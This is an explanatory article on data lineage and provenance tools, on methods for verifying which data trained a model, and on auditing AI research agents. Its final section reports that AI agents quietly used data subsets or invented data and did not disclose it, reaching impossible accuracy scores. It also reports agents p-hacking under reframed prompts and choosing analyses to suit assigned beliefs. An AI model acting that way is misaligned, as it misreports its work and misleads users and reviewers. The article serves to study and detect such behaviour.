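A .science file is a compressed folder that holds the conversation, the files, the records that link them, and a manifest with the size and hash of each item.

The developers audited one package in which an agent had studied whether trials of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, had results available in a registry. All 100 manifest entries matched their sizes and SHA-256 values. The developers then used the records to trace one table, trial_calculations.csv, to the message that set the task, the completed code run that produced the table, and a review that had checked it.

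These links point to a particular version of the table because people keep changing files without renaming them. In a separate test, the developers asked for the average of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, which is 7, and planted a first version that gave 8. That version failed review, which led to a corrected second version. The developers then changed the file again without requesting another review. After export and import, the program still showed the first version as failed, the second as corrected and the third as unreviewed. If the records had linked the review to the file name, the third version might have appeared to have passed.

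The same session included a plan for another statistical test that nobody ran. The package kept the plan but did not list it as a run. The distinction also matters for exclusion rules, since a rule in the protocol to exclude patients under 18 does not show that anyone excluded them.

The developers also put the same material in an ordinary folder with good documentation. They chose seven questions in advance, such as which task a file belonged to, and found evidence to answer all seven in both the folder and the package. A careful researcher can therefore give readers as much information without the format. The format's advantage is that the program keeps the records and the links stay intact when the material moves to another project. All 146 details the developers compared after import were correct, but they came from one session on one installation, and no outside reader took part.

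### An empty list of inputs

The format has a list for recording which inputs went into each version of a file. In the glioblastoma package, that list was empty. Readers can still find the main input by opening the script and the saved data, but they may overlook other inputs.

For this reason the developers don't claim that their dependency graph, the map of what each file depended on, is complete. When the program exports a session, it starts with the selected files and follows the recorded links until it finds nothing new, so it misses any dependency it never recorded. Checking the manifest wouldn't reveal the omission either, because all 100 entries would still match if the program had failed to list a 101st file.

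The program also distinguishes files attached to a message from files it detected the agent opening. Neither proves that the file affected the result, since an attached file may never be opened, and code can open a file and ignore it. If the graph used the same arrow for all of these, readers could mistake an attachment for a proven input.

The developers reran the script offline on its saved input and reproduced two tables byte for byte. The script screened 93 trials and excluded 13, leaving 80. Readers can check those 13 exclusions against the screening rule. The rerun did not repeat the original registry search, so readers would have to repeat it themselves to find out whether it missed any trials.

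The format is better at showing deliberate omissions. If a researcher leaves a file out of the package, the manifest still lists it and marks its contents as withheld. In the test, the program blocked an attempt to leave out a data file that the calculation had used. But these safeguards apply to whole files, not to the rows inside them.

### Four nodes from download to dataset

Lineage records are easier to exchange if different programs describe them in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a common model called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three basic types:

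- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a script is an activity.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

For the hospital trial, a small graph with four nodes could look like this:

```
entity     export.csv      downloaded from the hospital, 2 March
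activity   cleaning        run of clean.R, 3 March
entity     analysis.csv    the analysis dataset
agent      analyst

cleaning       used                export.csv
analysis.csv   wasGeneratedBy      cleaning
analysis.csv   wasDerivedFrom      export.csv
cleaning       wasAssociatedWith   analyst
```

Starting from analysis.csv, a reader can follow the links back to the cleaning run, the downloaded file and the person responsible.

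The third link records something the first two do not. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV does not define when one entity derives from another, leaving this to be "determined by unspecified means", so readers have to rely on the judgement of whoever recorded the link.

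Each entity also has to be specific enough to distinguish one version of a file from another. In PROV, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. If the analyst deletes 25 rows from export.csv on the evening of 2 March, the edited file is a new entity, even though its name is the same. An accurate graph would add one node for the edit and another for the edited file. If the analyst leaves them out, the graph looks just like the one above. Comparing the edited file's hash with a hash of the original download would expose the change.

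Software can check a PROV record for contradictions, such as a script using a file before the file existed, but it can't detect a missing node if the rest of the graph is consistent.

PROV also has no standard way to mark a list as complete, unless the list is empty. In one of W3C's examples, a collection has three known members and "may have other members". A PROV record that lists 175 patients therefore doesn't rule out others. Users can add their own field for the expected number, but other programs may not be able to interpret it.

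### RO-Crate, DataLad and OpenLineage

PROV is only a way of describing lineage. Other tools package the descriptions with the data or create them while code runs.

RO-Crate, short for Research Object Crate, does the packaging. A crate is a folder of files with a description called ro-crate-metadata.json, which both people and programs can read. It can give the author, licence and source of each file, and it can describe a run of code. The cleaning step would look roughly like this:

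```
{ "@id": "#cleaning",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "instrument": {"@id": "clean.R"},
  "object":     {"@id": "export.csv"},
  "result":     {"@id": "analysis.csv"} }
```

Here, "instrument" means the program, "object" means the input, and "result" means the output. A .science package contains an RO-Crate description and its own more detailed records. A crate can be valid without describing every file or any run of code, so a valid crate may still have incomplete lineage.

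DataLad is a version-control system for data, built on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. An analyst can run a script through DataLad with a command such as:

```
datalad run -i export.csv -o analysis.csv "Rscript clean.R"
```

DataLad runs the script, saves the changed files as a new version, and stores the command in the history with the listed inputs and outputs. Someone else can later rerun the command and see whether the output changes.

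By default, DataLad won't run the command if the folder has unsaved changes. An analyst who has edited a file by hand must first save the edit as a separate version, which a reader can compare with the previous one. However, DataLad does not check whether the script read files that the analyst did not list as inputs.

OpenLineage is a standard for reporting lineage from data pipelines, which often run automatically every day. A pipeline sends a message, called an event, when a job starts and another when it finishes or fails. Each event identifies the job and the run, and can name the datasets that went in and came out. Optional fields can add row counts or show which columns fed which. The main contents of an event from the cleaning step might be:

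| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | Complete |
| Job | clean_trial_data |
| Input | hospital_export, 200 rows |
| Output | analysis_dataset, 175 rows |

Monitoring software could then raise an alarm because a step that should keep every patient has lost an eighth of them. Without the optional counts, the event would show only that one dataset was used to produce the other.

The counts come from the pipeline, so they are not an independent control total. For example, a job that started from one of England's truncated Covid-19 spreadsheets would have reported no loss.

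### Files, columns and rows

Lineage can link whole files, columns or individual rows. Suppose an age filter removes 100 of the trial's 200 patients, including patient 104:

| Level | Example of a link | What changes after the filter | Why is patient 104 missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | analysis.csv came from export.csv | Nothing | No answer |
| Column | "recovered" came from "outcome_code" | At most, a note that the filter used the age column | No answer for her in particular |
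| Row | Row 87 came from patient 103's record | 100 source rows no longer lead to an output row | Her row reached the filter and went no further |

The file-level graph is correct whether the filter removes half the patients or none, so a reader can't use it to find out what happened to a particular patient.

Row-level lineage is harder to maintain than file-level lineage because it has many more links. A pipeline that takes a million rows through ten steps needs about ten links between files but about ten million between rows.

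Some large lineage systems deliberately don't record how a process changed the data. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) reviews several of them. Meta's system covers graphs with billions of nodes and records which process produced a table, but not what the process did to the contents, because its designers excluded everything below the dataset level from its scope.

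The review also covers Vamsa, which analyses data-science code without running it to work out which source columns a model uses. noWorkflow records function calls in Python code, so a function that processes every patient in one call appears as a single node. PROLIT uses a language model to divide the code into steps and annotate them, and offers four levels of detail, the finest of which links individual cells.

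Abramyan and colleagues built CompProv to record individual arithmetic operations, with a reported overhead of 2.1 to 10.4 times. Such a record could include every addition used to calculate the drug's recovery rate, but it can't restore information that nobody recorded. When Abramyan and colleagues reconstructed a published calibration of a gauge block, a metal block used as a standard of length, they could not recover seven of the calibration's 13 inputs from the published record.

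### Asking why a record is missing

Database researchers use "why-not provenance" for methods that explain why a record is absent from a result. An early example is Chapman and Jagadish (2009), in *Why not?*. Methods in this tradition look for the step that lost the record, which researchers call a "picky" step. Diestelkämper, Glavic and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

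1. Find the source rows that could have produced the missing result.
2. Follow the rows derived from them, called successors, through each step.
3. Look for a step that receives a successor but passes none on.

Take the hospital export of 10,000 patient records, of which the analysis used 9,412. A reader wants to know why patient 104 isn't among them:

| Step | Patient 104 before | Patient 104 after |
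|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Present | Present |
| Apply the age rule | Present | Present |
| Add clinic details | Present | Absent |
| Fit the regression | Absent | Absent |

The step that added clinic details lost 61 patients, according to the row ledger, and the trace shows that patient 104 was one of them.

Either the join or the clinic file could be at fault. A left join would have kept her, and so would a clinic file that included her clinic. Herschel and Hernández, in *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries*, look for explanations based on the source data. The analyst has to know more about the clinic to decide which correction is right.

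The search for a picky step can also fail. Diestelkämper and colleagues describe a case in which two source rows match the missing result and the successor of one is still in the output, so the method doesn't find the steps at fault. Something similar could happen if patient 104 had been admitted in both March and June and a filter removed only the June admission. If the reader's question matched any of her admissions, the method would find the March one in the output and identify no step. To find the filter, the reader would have to ask specifically about the June admission.

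Broad questions can also have too many answers. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (2020) gives the example of a customer who complains that a search of Airbnb listings shows no shared rooms. One explanation is that a shared room called Central Place exists, but the database doesn't list it as available on 9 November 2016 for $130. The same could be true of every other combination of room, date and price, and 1,000 rooms, 365 dates and 100 prices would give 36.5 million combinations. Some methods list all the explanations and others return just one, which may not be the most useful.

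Questions about a single patient with a known number avoid most of this problem, but only if her record is somewhere in the database. *PUG* (2018) describes a system that answers both why and why-not questions. It makes a closed-world assumption, meaning that it uses only values that appear in the database or in the query. Without some such limit, the number of possible missing records would be infinite. But if someone deleted patient 104 before loading the data, such a system could report at most that the source table has no row for her, which is also what it would report for a patient who never existed.

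### Declared and observed lineage

An analyst can write down the lineage (declared lineage), or software can capture it as programs read and write files (observed lineage). DataLad combines the two, detecting which files have changed but relying on the analyst to list the inputs. ReproZip, another tool in Abramyan and colleagues' review, monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system, so it can detect files the analyst forgot to list.

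Declared lineage can cover steps that no software records, such as a phone call in which a clinic corrects a patient's date of birth. It can also include the analyst's reasons. But people forget steps, and a dishonest analyst can leave out an inconvenient one. Abramyan and colleagues cite research on software projects which found that recording data by hand systematically distorts it, whatever the recorder intends.

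Observed lineage depends less on memory, but it covers only the programs that the software watches. It may show that a script opened a file without showing what the script did with it. How much a reader can reconstruct also varies between systems. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compared sample records from six kinds of AI agent software and rated them between 42.9% and 85.7% complete, though this was a one-person pilot with a single constructed example of each.

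A reader with both records can compare the declared lineage with the observed lineage. A file that appears only in the observed lineage may be an input the analyst forgot to declare. If a file appears only in the declared lineage, the script may never have used it, or it may have come in through a program the software was not monitoring.

### Where the trail breaks

Lineage records can miss manual edits. If an analyst deletes rows from a CSV file in Excel and the lineage software tracks only R, the record will begin when the R script reads the shortened file. Running everything through scripts makes such edits less likely.

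If the analyst downloads the file in a web browser and drags it into the project folder, the tracking software may record only that a file appeared there, in which case the graph would have no link to the source. A script that downloads the file can record the address, the time and the exact query. When the provider offers only a web form, the analyst has to keep the order confirmation or write down the options they selected.

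Sometimes all the files are present but nobody can link their rows. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) is an example. It compared how well 27 ways of representing speech, most of them taken from AI models, reflected the acoustic differences between vowels in 15 languages. Each representation gives a list of numbers for each vowel in a recording. Khaous and Wisniewski stored each list with the name of its vowel, but with nothing to identify the stretch of audio it came from.

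Researchers routinely discard very short vowels because they are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski wanted to study this exclusion rule, but they couldn't match most of the rows to the lengths of the vowels. They could vary the minimum length, from 0 to 100 milliseconds, for only eight of the 27 representations. They estimate that extracting the other 19 again would take about three days on a graphics processor. They had not falsified anything, and a file-level graph could still have linked the stored numbers correctly to the recordings.

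Polish was the only language in which a simple acoustic measure did better than the speech model, and raising the minimum length cut the measure's lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

Khaous and Wisniewski also tested a check that takes less work, comparing the mix of vowels in the removed and retained records. They had predicted that a larger difference would go with a larger effect on the results, but across the 15 languages the correlation was only 0.118 (p = 0.676). Russian lost the largest share of its vowels, but the rule's effect there was only the fourth largest. Comparing removed and retained records, as one could do with England's late Covid-19 cases, is still a good way to find out what a filter removed. Measuring the filter's effect on the results means running the analysis with and without it, which requires a link from each row to its source.

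Keeping that link would have taken very little storage. A list of 1,024 numbers takes up 4,096 bytes at four bytes each, and an identifier for the stretch of audio would add about eight more.

Some of the study's model versions are also uncertain. It used 11 models from a public website, and for six of them the computer held two versions with no record of which one had produced the stored numbers. Khaous and Wisniewski consider this doubt impossible to resolve, but running both versions and comparing their output with the stored numbers might resolve it. If both gave the same output, the difference would not matter for these results.

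Missing records are hardest to notice when the trace begins after the filtering. The rerun of the glioblastoma analysis started from a saved file of 93 trials, and the graph for the hospital trial could start from a file of 175 patients. Either lineage could be accurate for every row and still omit records that someone removed earlier. Readers should therefore find out who issued the oldest file in the graph and ask that person or organisation how many records it contained.

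## Model training: checking that the declared data were used

A lineage graph can link an AI model to its declared training data, but readers have to trust the developer that the link is accurate. The developer may have skipped some of the declared data or used data that it never declared. Readers can check an ordinary analysis by rerunning the code on the dataset and comparing the results, but training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, so hardly anyone can repeat it.

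*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gave the first detailed treatment of this problem for neural networks. It uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model. The concept builds on the earlier idea of proof of learning, which was meant to settle who owns a model. Proof of learning only has to withstand cheats who use less computing power than the original training took, but a developer hiding its data might be willing to use more.

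### What the developer hands over

The developer is the "prover", and the outsider, perhaps a regulator or an auditor, is the "verifier". The developer gives the verifier a training transcript with three parts:

- the training data, in the order in which the model received them
- the settings, such as the model's design and the random seeds
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at intervals during the run

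Developers of large models already save checkpoints during training. Each segment of the run between neighbouring checkpoints has its own share of the data.

The idea of a transcript comes from proof of learning. Shavit (2023) adapted it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that governments monitor large training runs. He gives four reasons why a verifier can't simply repeat the whole run. Repeating it would cost as much as the original training. The developer probably wouldn't want to reveal its data and settings. Because of small variations in the hardware, the repeated run would not produce exactly the same final weights. And a developer might be able to construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every model's training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

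The verifier can still repeat a few segments, though. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data declared for that segment, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. It has to allow a small difference because of the hardware variations. Most of the paper is about tests that take less computation, cover every segment, and help the verifier choose which ones to retrain.

### A seed made from the data

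Training software uses a random seed to set the model's initial weights and shuffle the data. If developers could choose any seed and any order, they would have more freedom to construct a false transcript. Choi and colleagues therefore require a seed computed from the dataset itself:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data points, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The program hashes every data point, joins the hashes with r, and hashes the result.

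Later changing even one character in one document changes the seed and the whole order. Suppose a developer trains on a million documents in 18 segments, then deletes a thousand embarrassing ones from the list before showing it to the verifier. The shortened list gives a new seed and a new shuffle, in which only about one document in 18 falls in the same segment as before, so the declared order no longer matches the checkpoints.

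With the trial data, a hash protected the file only if somebody had stored or time-stamped it early enough. In model training, the developer doesn't have to publish anything beforehand, because the order of the data leaves traces in the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed afterwards from the hashes of the data points alone.

The seed also determines which data points the developer holds back from training. These validation points, which the memorisation test relies on, are the last ones in the shuffled order, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

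### What the model has just seen

A language model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts it. Models usually have a lower loss on text from their training data than on comparable new text. Choi and colleagues found that the difference is largest just after the model has trained on the text, then gradually fades. They define:

memorisation = average loss on validation points − loss on this point

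Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 at some checkpoint and the loss on a certain paragraph is 3.05. The memorisation of that paragraph is the difference, 0.15. If it was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, the gain is 0.14, which suggests the model trained on the paragraph between the two checkpoints. A single paragraph is weak evidence because losses vary for many reasons, but thousands of paragraphs give a clear pattern.

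For each segment of a training run, the team plotted average memorisation of that segment's data at every checkpoint. Memorisation peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. The same pattern appeared in a run that went through the data twice. It did not appear when the team grouped the data in a random order that the run had not used, so the effect depended on when the model saw the data.

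The verifier can use this to check the declared order. It finds the median gain for the whole training set at one checkpoint, then samples points from the segment declared to come just before that checkpoint. If the declared order is wrong, each sampled point has about a 50% chance of having a gain above the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.002, which is good evidence that the order is right.

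### An upper limit on what was skipped

If the developer left some of the declared points out of training, the memorisation gains for those points should look like those of validation points, which the model was not trained on either. The verifier can use this to estimate the largest share of the declared points that the developer could have left out.

The verifier first finds a low cutoff, such as the gain that 10% of validation points fall below. Few of the points that the model trained on should fall below it, but about 10% of the skipped ones should. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of a segment, then

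share of claimed points below = (1 − κ) × share of trained points below + κ × share of validation points below

The first term on the right can't be negative, so

κ ≤ share of claimed points below ÷ share of validation points below

(The paper's formula for a point being "below" the cutoff has its inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the test should follow the text.)

Suppose only 0.2% of trained points fall below the 10% cutoff. The limits would then be:

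| Fraction skipped | Claimed points below the cutoff | Upper limit on the fraction skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.69% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 5.10% | 51.0% |
| 95% | 9.51% | 95.1% |

These limits are close to the true values because the trained points rarely fall below the cutoff. If 4% of them fell below it, even a developer who had skipped nothing would get a limit of 40%. A low limit is therefore good evidence that the developer used nearly all of the declared data in that segment, but a high one may mean only that the model memorised little.

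For this reason the limit does not prove that the developer left anything out. It flags segments that the verifier should retrain.

### The experiments

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The team trained the model for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the training run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

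They then simulated developers who had skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data. For each level, they calculated the limit from 1% of the training data and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The limit was close to zero when no data were missing, and it consistently separated honest segments from those missing even 5%.

The results also held for two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but the limit was too loose to be useful for one with 70 million. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for tests on large models, but it weakened towards the end of training in the smallest one. All of these were language models, and Choi and colleagues say that models trained on less data over many passes, such as image models, may need a different test.

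The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the verifier draws three samples, each 1% the size of the segment: one from the segment, one from the validation points and one from the whole training set. The verifier calculates losses at two checkpoints for the first sample and at one checkpoint for each of the others, which makes four sets of losses. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This excludes retraining, which adds another 5.6% for each retrained segment in a run with 18 segments.

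The paper doesn't report retraining a segment with skipped data. Its claim that the weights would differ is an inference from an experiment with added data, in which they did differ. This inference seems reasonable for large omissions, but it gives little indication of how small an omission retraining could confirm.

### Data that the developer did not declare

The memorisation test works only on data that the verifier has. The verifier can calculate the model's loss on a document that the developer claims to have used, but can't check for one used secretly without knowing which text to test.

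To show this, the team added undeclared data to one segment of a GPT-2 run: 50% more text from the same source in one version, and 5% from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in another. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because the model had still trained on all of the declared points.

Retraining did detect the additions. When the team trained on the declared data alone, the resulting weights were too far from the reported checkpoint. The verifier doesn't need the undeclared data for this comparison, because the declared data should account for the whole change in the weights. Any unexplained remainder means that the transcript is wrong, but the comparison doesn't identify the extra data.

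| | Memorisation test | Retraining a segment |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data not used | Flags a possible omission | Can confirm that the transcript is wrong |
| Undeclared data used | Misses it | Can confirm that the transcript is wrong |
| Coverage | Every segment | A few segments |

The verifier still has to choose the right segments. In the GPT-2 experiment, the altered segment stood out because the weights changed unusually far in it. Retraining random segments also helps if the additions are widespread, but smaller additions are harder to find. If half of the 18 segments were altered, three chosen at random would include at least one segment with undeclared data about 90% of the time.

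In the honesty-pledge paper, the insurer's own count revealed the surplus policies. When a developer trains a model, there may be no one else who has a list of the data used.

### Limits of the method

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved the procedure secure. Their experiments cover only some kinds of false transcript. The tests are meant for large discrepancies, so they can't show whether a developer used one copyrighted book or whether somebody planted a few harmful documents in the data.

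The seed requires the developer to have the data before training on them. This approach can be extended to data that arrive in large batches, but not to reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at a task become its training data. This is a serious gap because developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models.

The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the data, weights and code. To keep these confidential, Shavit suggests running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript, then load the matching files onto those computers. Setting up such a facility could be expensive, and both sides would have to agree that it was secure.

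Finally, even a perfect result would show only that the developer used the dataset it declared, not that the dataset was complete.

### Recording the run as it happens

Later work has tried to rely less on memorisation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a signed record of every training update. Before and after each update, it stores a short fingerprint of the weights, together with hashes of the data used. It then picks about 1% of the updates at random, runs them again, and compares the results. The software runs on the developer's computers during training, and the verifier checks the finished record.

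Replaying updates should detect undeclared data as well as skipped data, since either would make the replayed result differ from the original. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a run with 300 altered updates has about a 95% chance that at least one is checked. In their own comparison, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, removed and substituted data when the amount is large enough to poison a model. They found that the memorisation test could not reliably detect additions, which agrees with the GPT-2 result.

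A verifier can also search the record for a particular text, such as a test question that the model should not have seen during training. If the record is sound and contains no matching hash, that exact text was not in the training data.

For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead looks acceptable, though leading models are much larger. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the record, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. Checks based on saved checkpoints don't need this assumption, but they cover less.

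Other researchers want to replace this trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which CoSMeTIC uses for clinical studies. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs of training as still prototypes. According to Liu and Sharma, one system takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about a twelfth the size of the GPT-2 model above.

Several of these systems have the developer commit to the data in advance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The survey also covers ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model's weights and proves that training on the dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden dataset. For example, an auditor could request the number of records and compare it with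 a count from whoever supplied the data.

### ZKPROV: a dataset signed by an authority

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, start from the supplier. An authority, such as a hospital, puts its dataset in a hash tree and signs the root along with a description of the data. An AI company fine-tunes a model on the dataset. When a user asks the model a question, the company returns the answer with zero-knowledge proofs of four statements:

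1. The authority signed the description of the dataset.
2. The company correctly calculated certain check values from the change in the model's weights and from numbers tied to the signed description.
3. The stated change in the weights equals the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones.
4. The proof belongs to this dataset description, question and answer, so nobody can reuse it for another answer.

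The user learns neither the patients' records nor the model's weights. Namazi and colleagues say the proofs give a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data.

I don't think the four statements support this, because none of them covers a training step. The third confirms a subtraction, which is correct whatever caused the weights to change. The check values in the second connect the weights to a signature but don't show that the records influenced the weights. The paper's formal definition of a successful forgery is also narrower than its claim, since it counts only proofs that rely on a description the authority never signed.

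ZKPROV helps with authenticity and fixity, because the company can't change the dataset and still pass it off as the signed version. But the proofs don't show that the company used all the records in training, and they can't show whether the hospital left patients out before signing. The system assumes that the signing authority is honest.

The time needed to make a proof is also unclear. For a model with 32 layers, one table gives 1.45 seconds, while a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. The same three timings also appear in two tables, once for 8, 16 and 32 layers and once for one, two and three datasets.

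Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a system that proves the training itself. This would fill the largest gap, because the signature would identify the hospital's dataset and the training proof would show what the company did with it.

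## AI agents as analysts: undisclosed subsets and lost rows

People also use trained models to analyse other data, and the model makes many of the choices a human analyst used to make. An AI agent is a language model that can run code and use other software. Given a dataset and a question, it can decide which files to open and which rows to drop, then write up the result, and its user may see only the write-up.

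In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research task from the first idea to a finished paper. Both sometimes used only part of the data they received, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the papers they produced.

### Scores above the possible maximum

Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in the models' training data: learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They supplied 20,000 sequences for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final test. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the tuning and test sets, and in half the runs they did the same to the training set.

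This limited the score a system could honestly get. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will match only 70% of them. A much higher score means that the system trained on the test labels or tested its method on other data.

Each system did 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found no training on test labels, but in seven runs a system had used a subset of the data or invented its own:

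| System | Run | Data used | Ceiling | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 11 | Invented | 70% | 66.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 16 | Subset | 70% | 71.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | Subset or invented | 80% | 80.3% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 7 | Subset or invented | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 8 | Subset or invented | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 11 | Subset or invented | 70% | 97.5% |
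| The AI Scientist v2 | 13 | Subset or invented | 70% | 100% |

Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose the change in either run. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out.

The four scores above 97% are impossible on the supplied data, but the ceiling is much weaker evidence about the other scores. If a perfect program were scored on a random 1,000 of the test sequences, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 71% would be unremarkable. The run with invented data scored below the ceiling, so the invention can be detected only from the system's own records.

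A row count would have exposed the subsets more directly. The test file has 10,000 rows, so a log showing that the program scored fewer would have led readers to ask why, even if they didn't know the ceiling. The log would also have shown that the invented sequences did not come from the supplied file.

### How a shortcut can become selection

An agent that uses a subset of the data has not necessarily picked the convenient rows. It may have taken a random tenth of the rows to save time. Similarly, according to its log, Agent Laboratory invented data to speed up training or prototyping.

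A shortcut can still lead to selection later, because both systems try several versions of an experiment and then choose one to develop or report. To see what drives that choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and tuning results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

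If one of the five versions happens to use invented sequences with no wrong labels and scores 100%, a system that favours high test scores will probably choose it, even though nobody set out to cheat. Luo and colleagues did not trace this process in the seven runs, but it would explain the perfect scores.

The systems also differed in how they chose datasets. Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names. When Agent Laboratory chose any, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, which is careless but does not favour a particular result. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest group, but this rose to 47% when the list included the best earlier score on each dataset, which shows how easy the dataset is.

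These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and only 40 runs tested how they handled the supplied data, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### Auditing the paper or the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot four faults in the systems' work: unsuitable benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the best results. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

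| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone barely helped the auditor. With the logs and code, the auditor could compare the reported result with everything the system had tried. The 74% does not measure how often an auditor would notice missing rows, because undisclosed subsets were not among the four faults and Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand.

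Fewer than half of a journal's submissions may also be faulty. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had a fault, this auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. An editor could use its flags to decide which logs to read first, but should not reject a paper based on a flag alone.

### Choosing data to suit a conclusion

Studies from 2026 tested more directly whether agents choose analyses to get a particular result. One form of this is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed data from four published political science papers with null or near-null results. The prompts varied in how they described the research and how hard they pressed for significance.

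According to Balani and Panda's (2026) summary of the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and the agents refused direct requests for significant findings as scientific misconduct. When the request was framed differently, the agents complied and searched systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates became more inflated when the research design left more choices open. This suggests that fixing the sample and outcome in advance would limit what an agent can do, as it does with human analysts.

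*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found that selective behaviour depended on the model and the context. Claude refused to pick the most compelling finding. But in a set of replayed analyses, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mainly because the agents had searched through alternatives, including different measures of employment. The agents seemed to base their choices partly on what they considered sensible, not only on significance.

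Agents can reach opposite conclusions even when nobody asks them for a significant result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief about the question. Agents working on the same question otherwise got the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous. The study covered four questions, on immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria, with 20 agents for each of two opposing personas. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one.

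Agents with opposite personas analysed whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The effects they reported differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposite views who had analysed the same survey. In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as they tried different analyses, and again when each agent chose one to report.

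Some of these choices concerned which observations to include, such as which countries and survey years. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from an analysis's choices whether its estimate would be positive or negative. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of countries was among the most useful predictors.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports.

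This kind of selection can satisfy the usual test of completeness. Suppose an agent reports that it excluded countries with poor immigration statistics. That rule accounts for every missing row, but readers would need the agent's log to learn that it tried 99 other analyses.

Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have reported:

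m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

For immigration, they logged over 6,000 analyses and kept the 4,392 that passed review. One human analysis with a strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 66 of the 4,392 were at least as negative (2 × 66/4,392 = 0.03).

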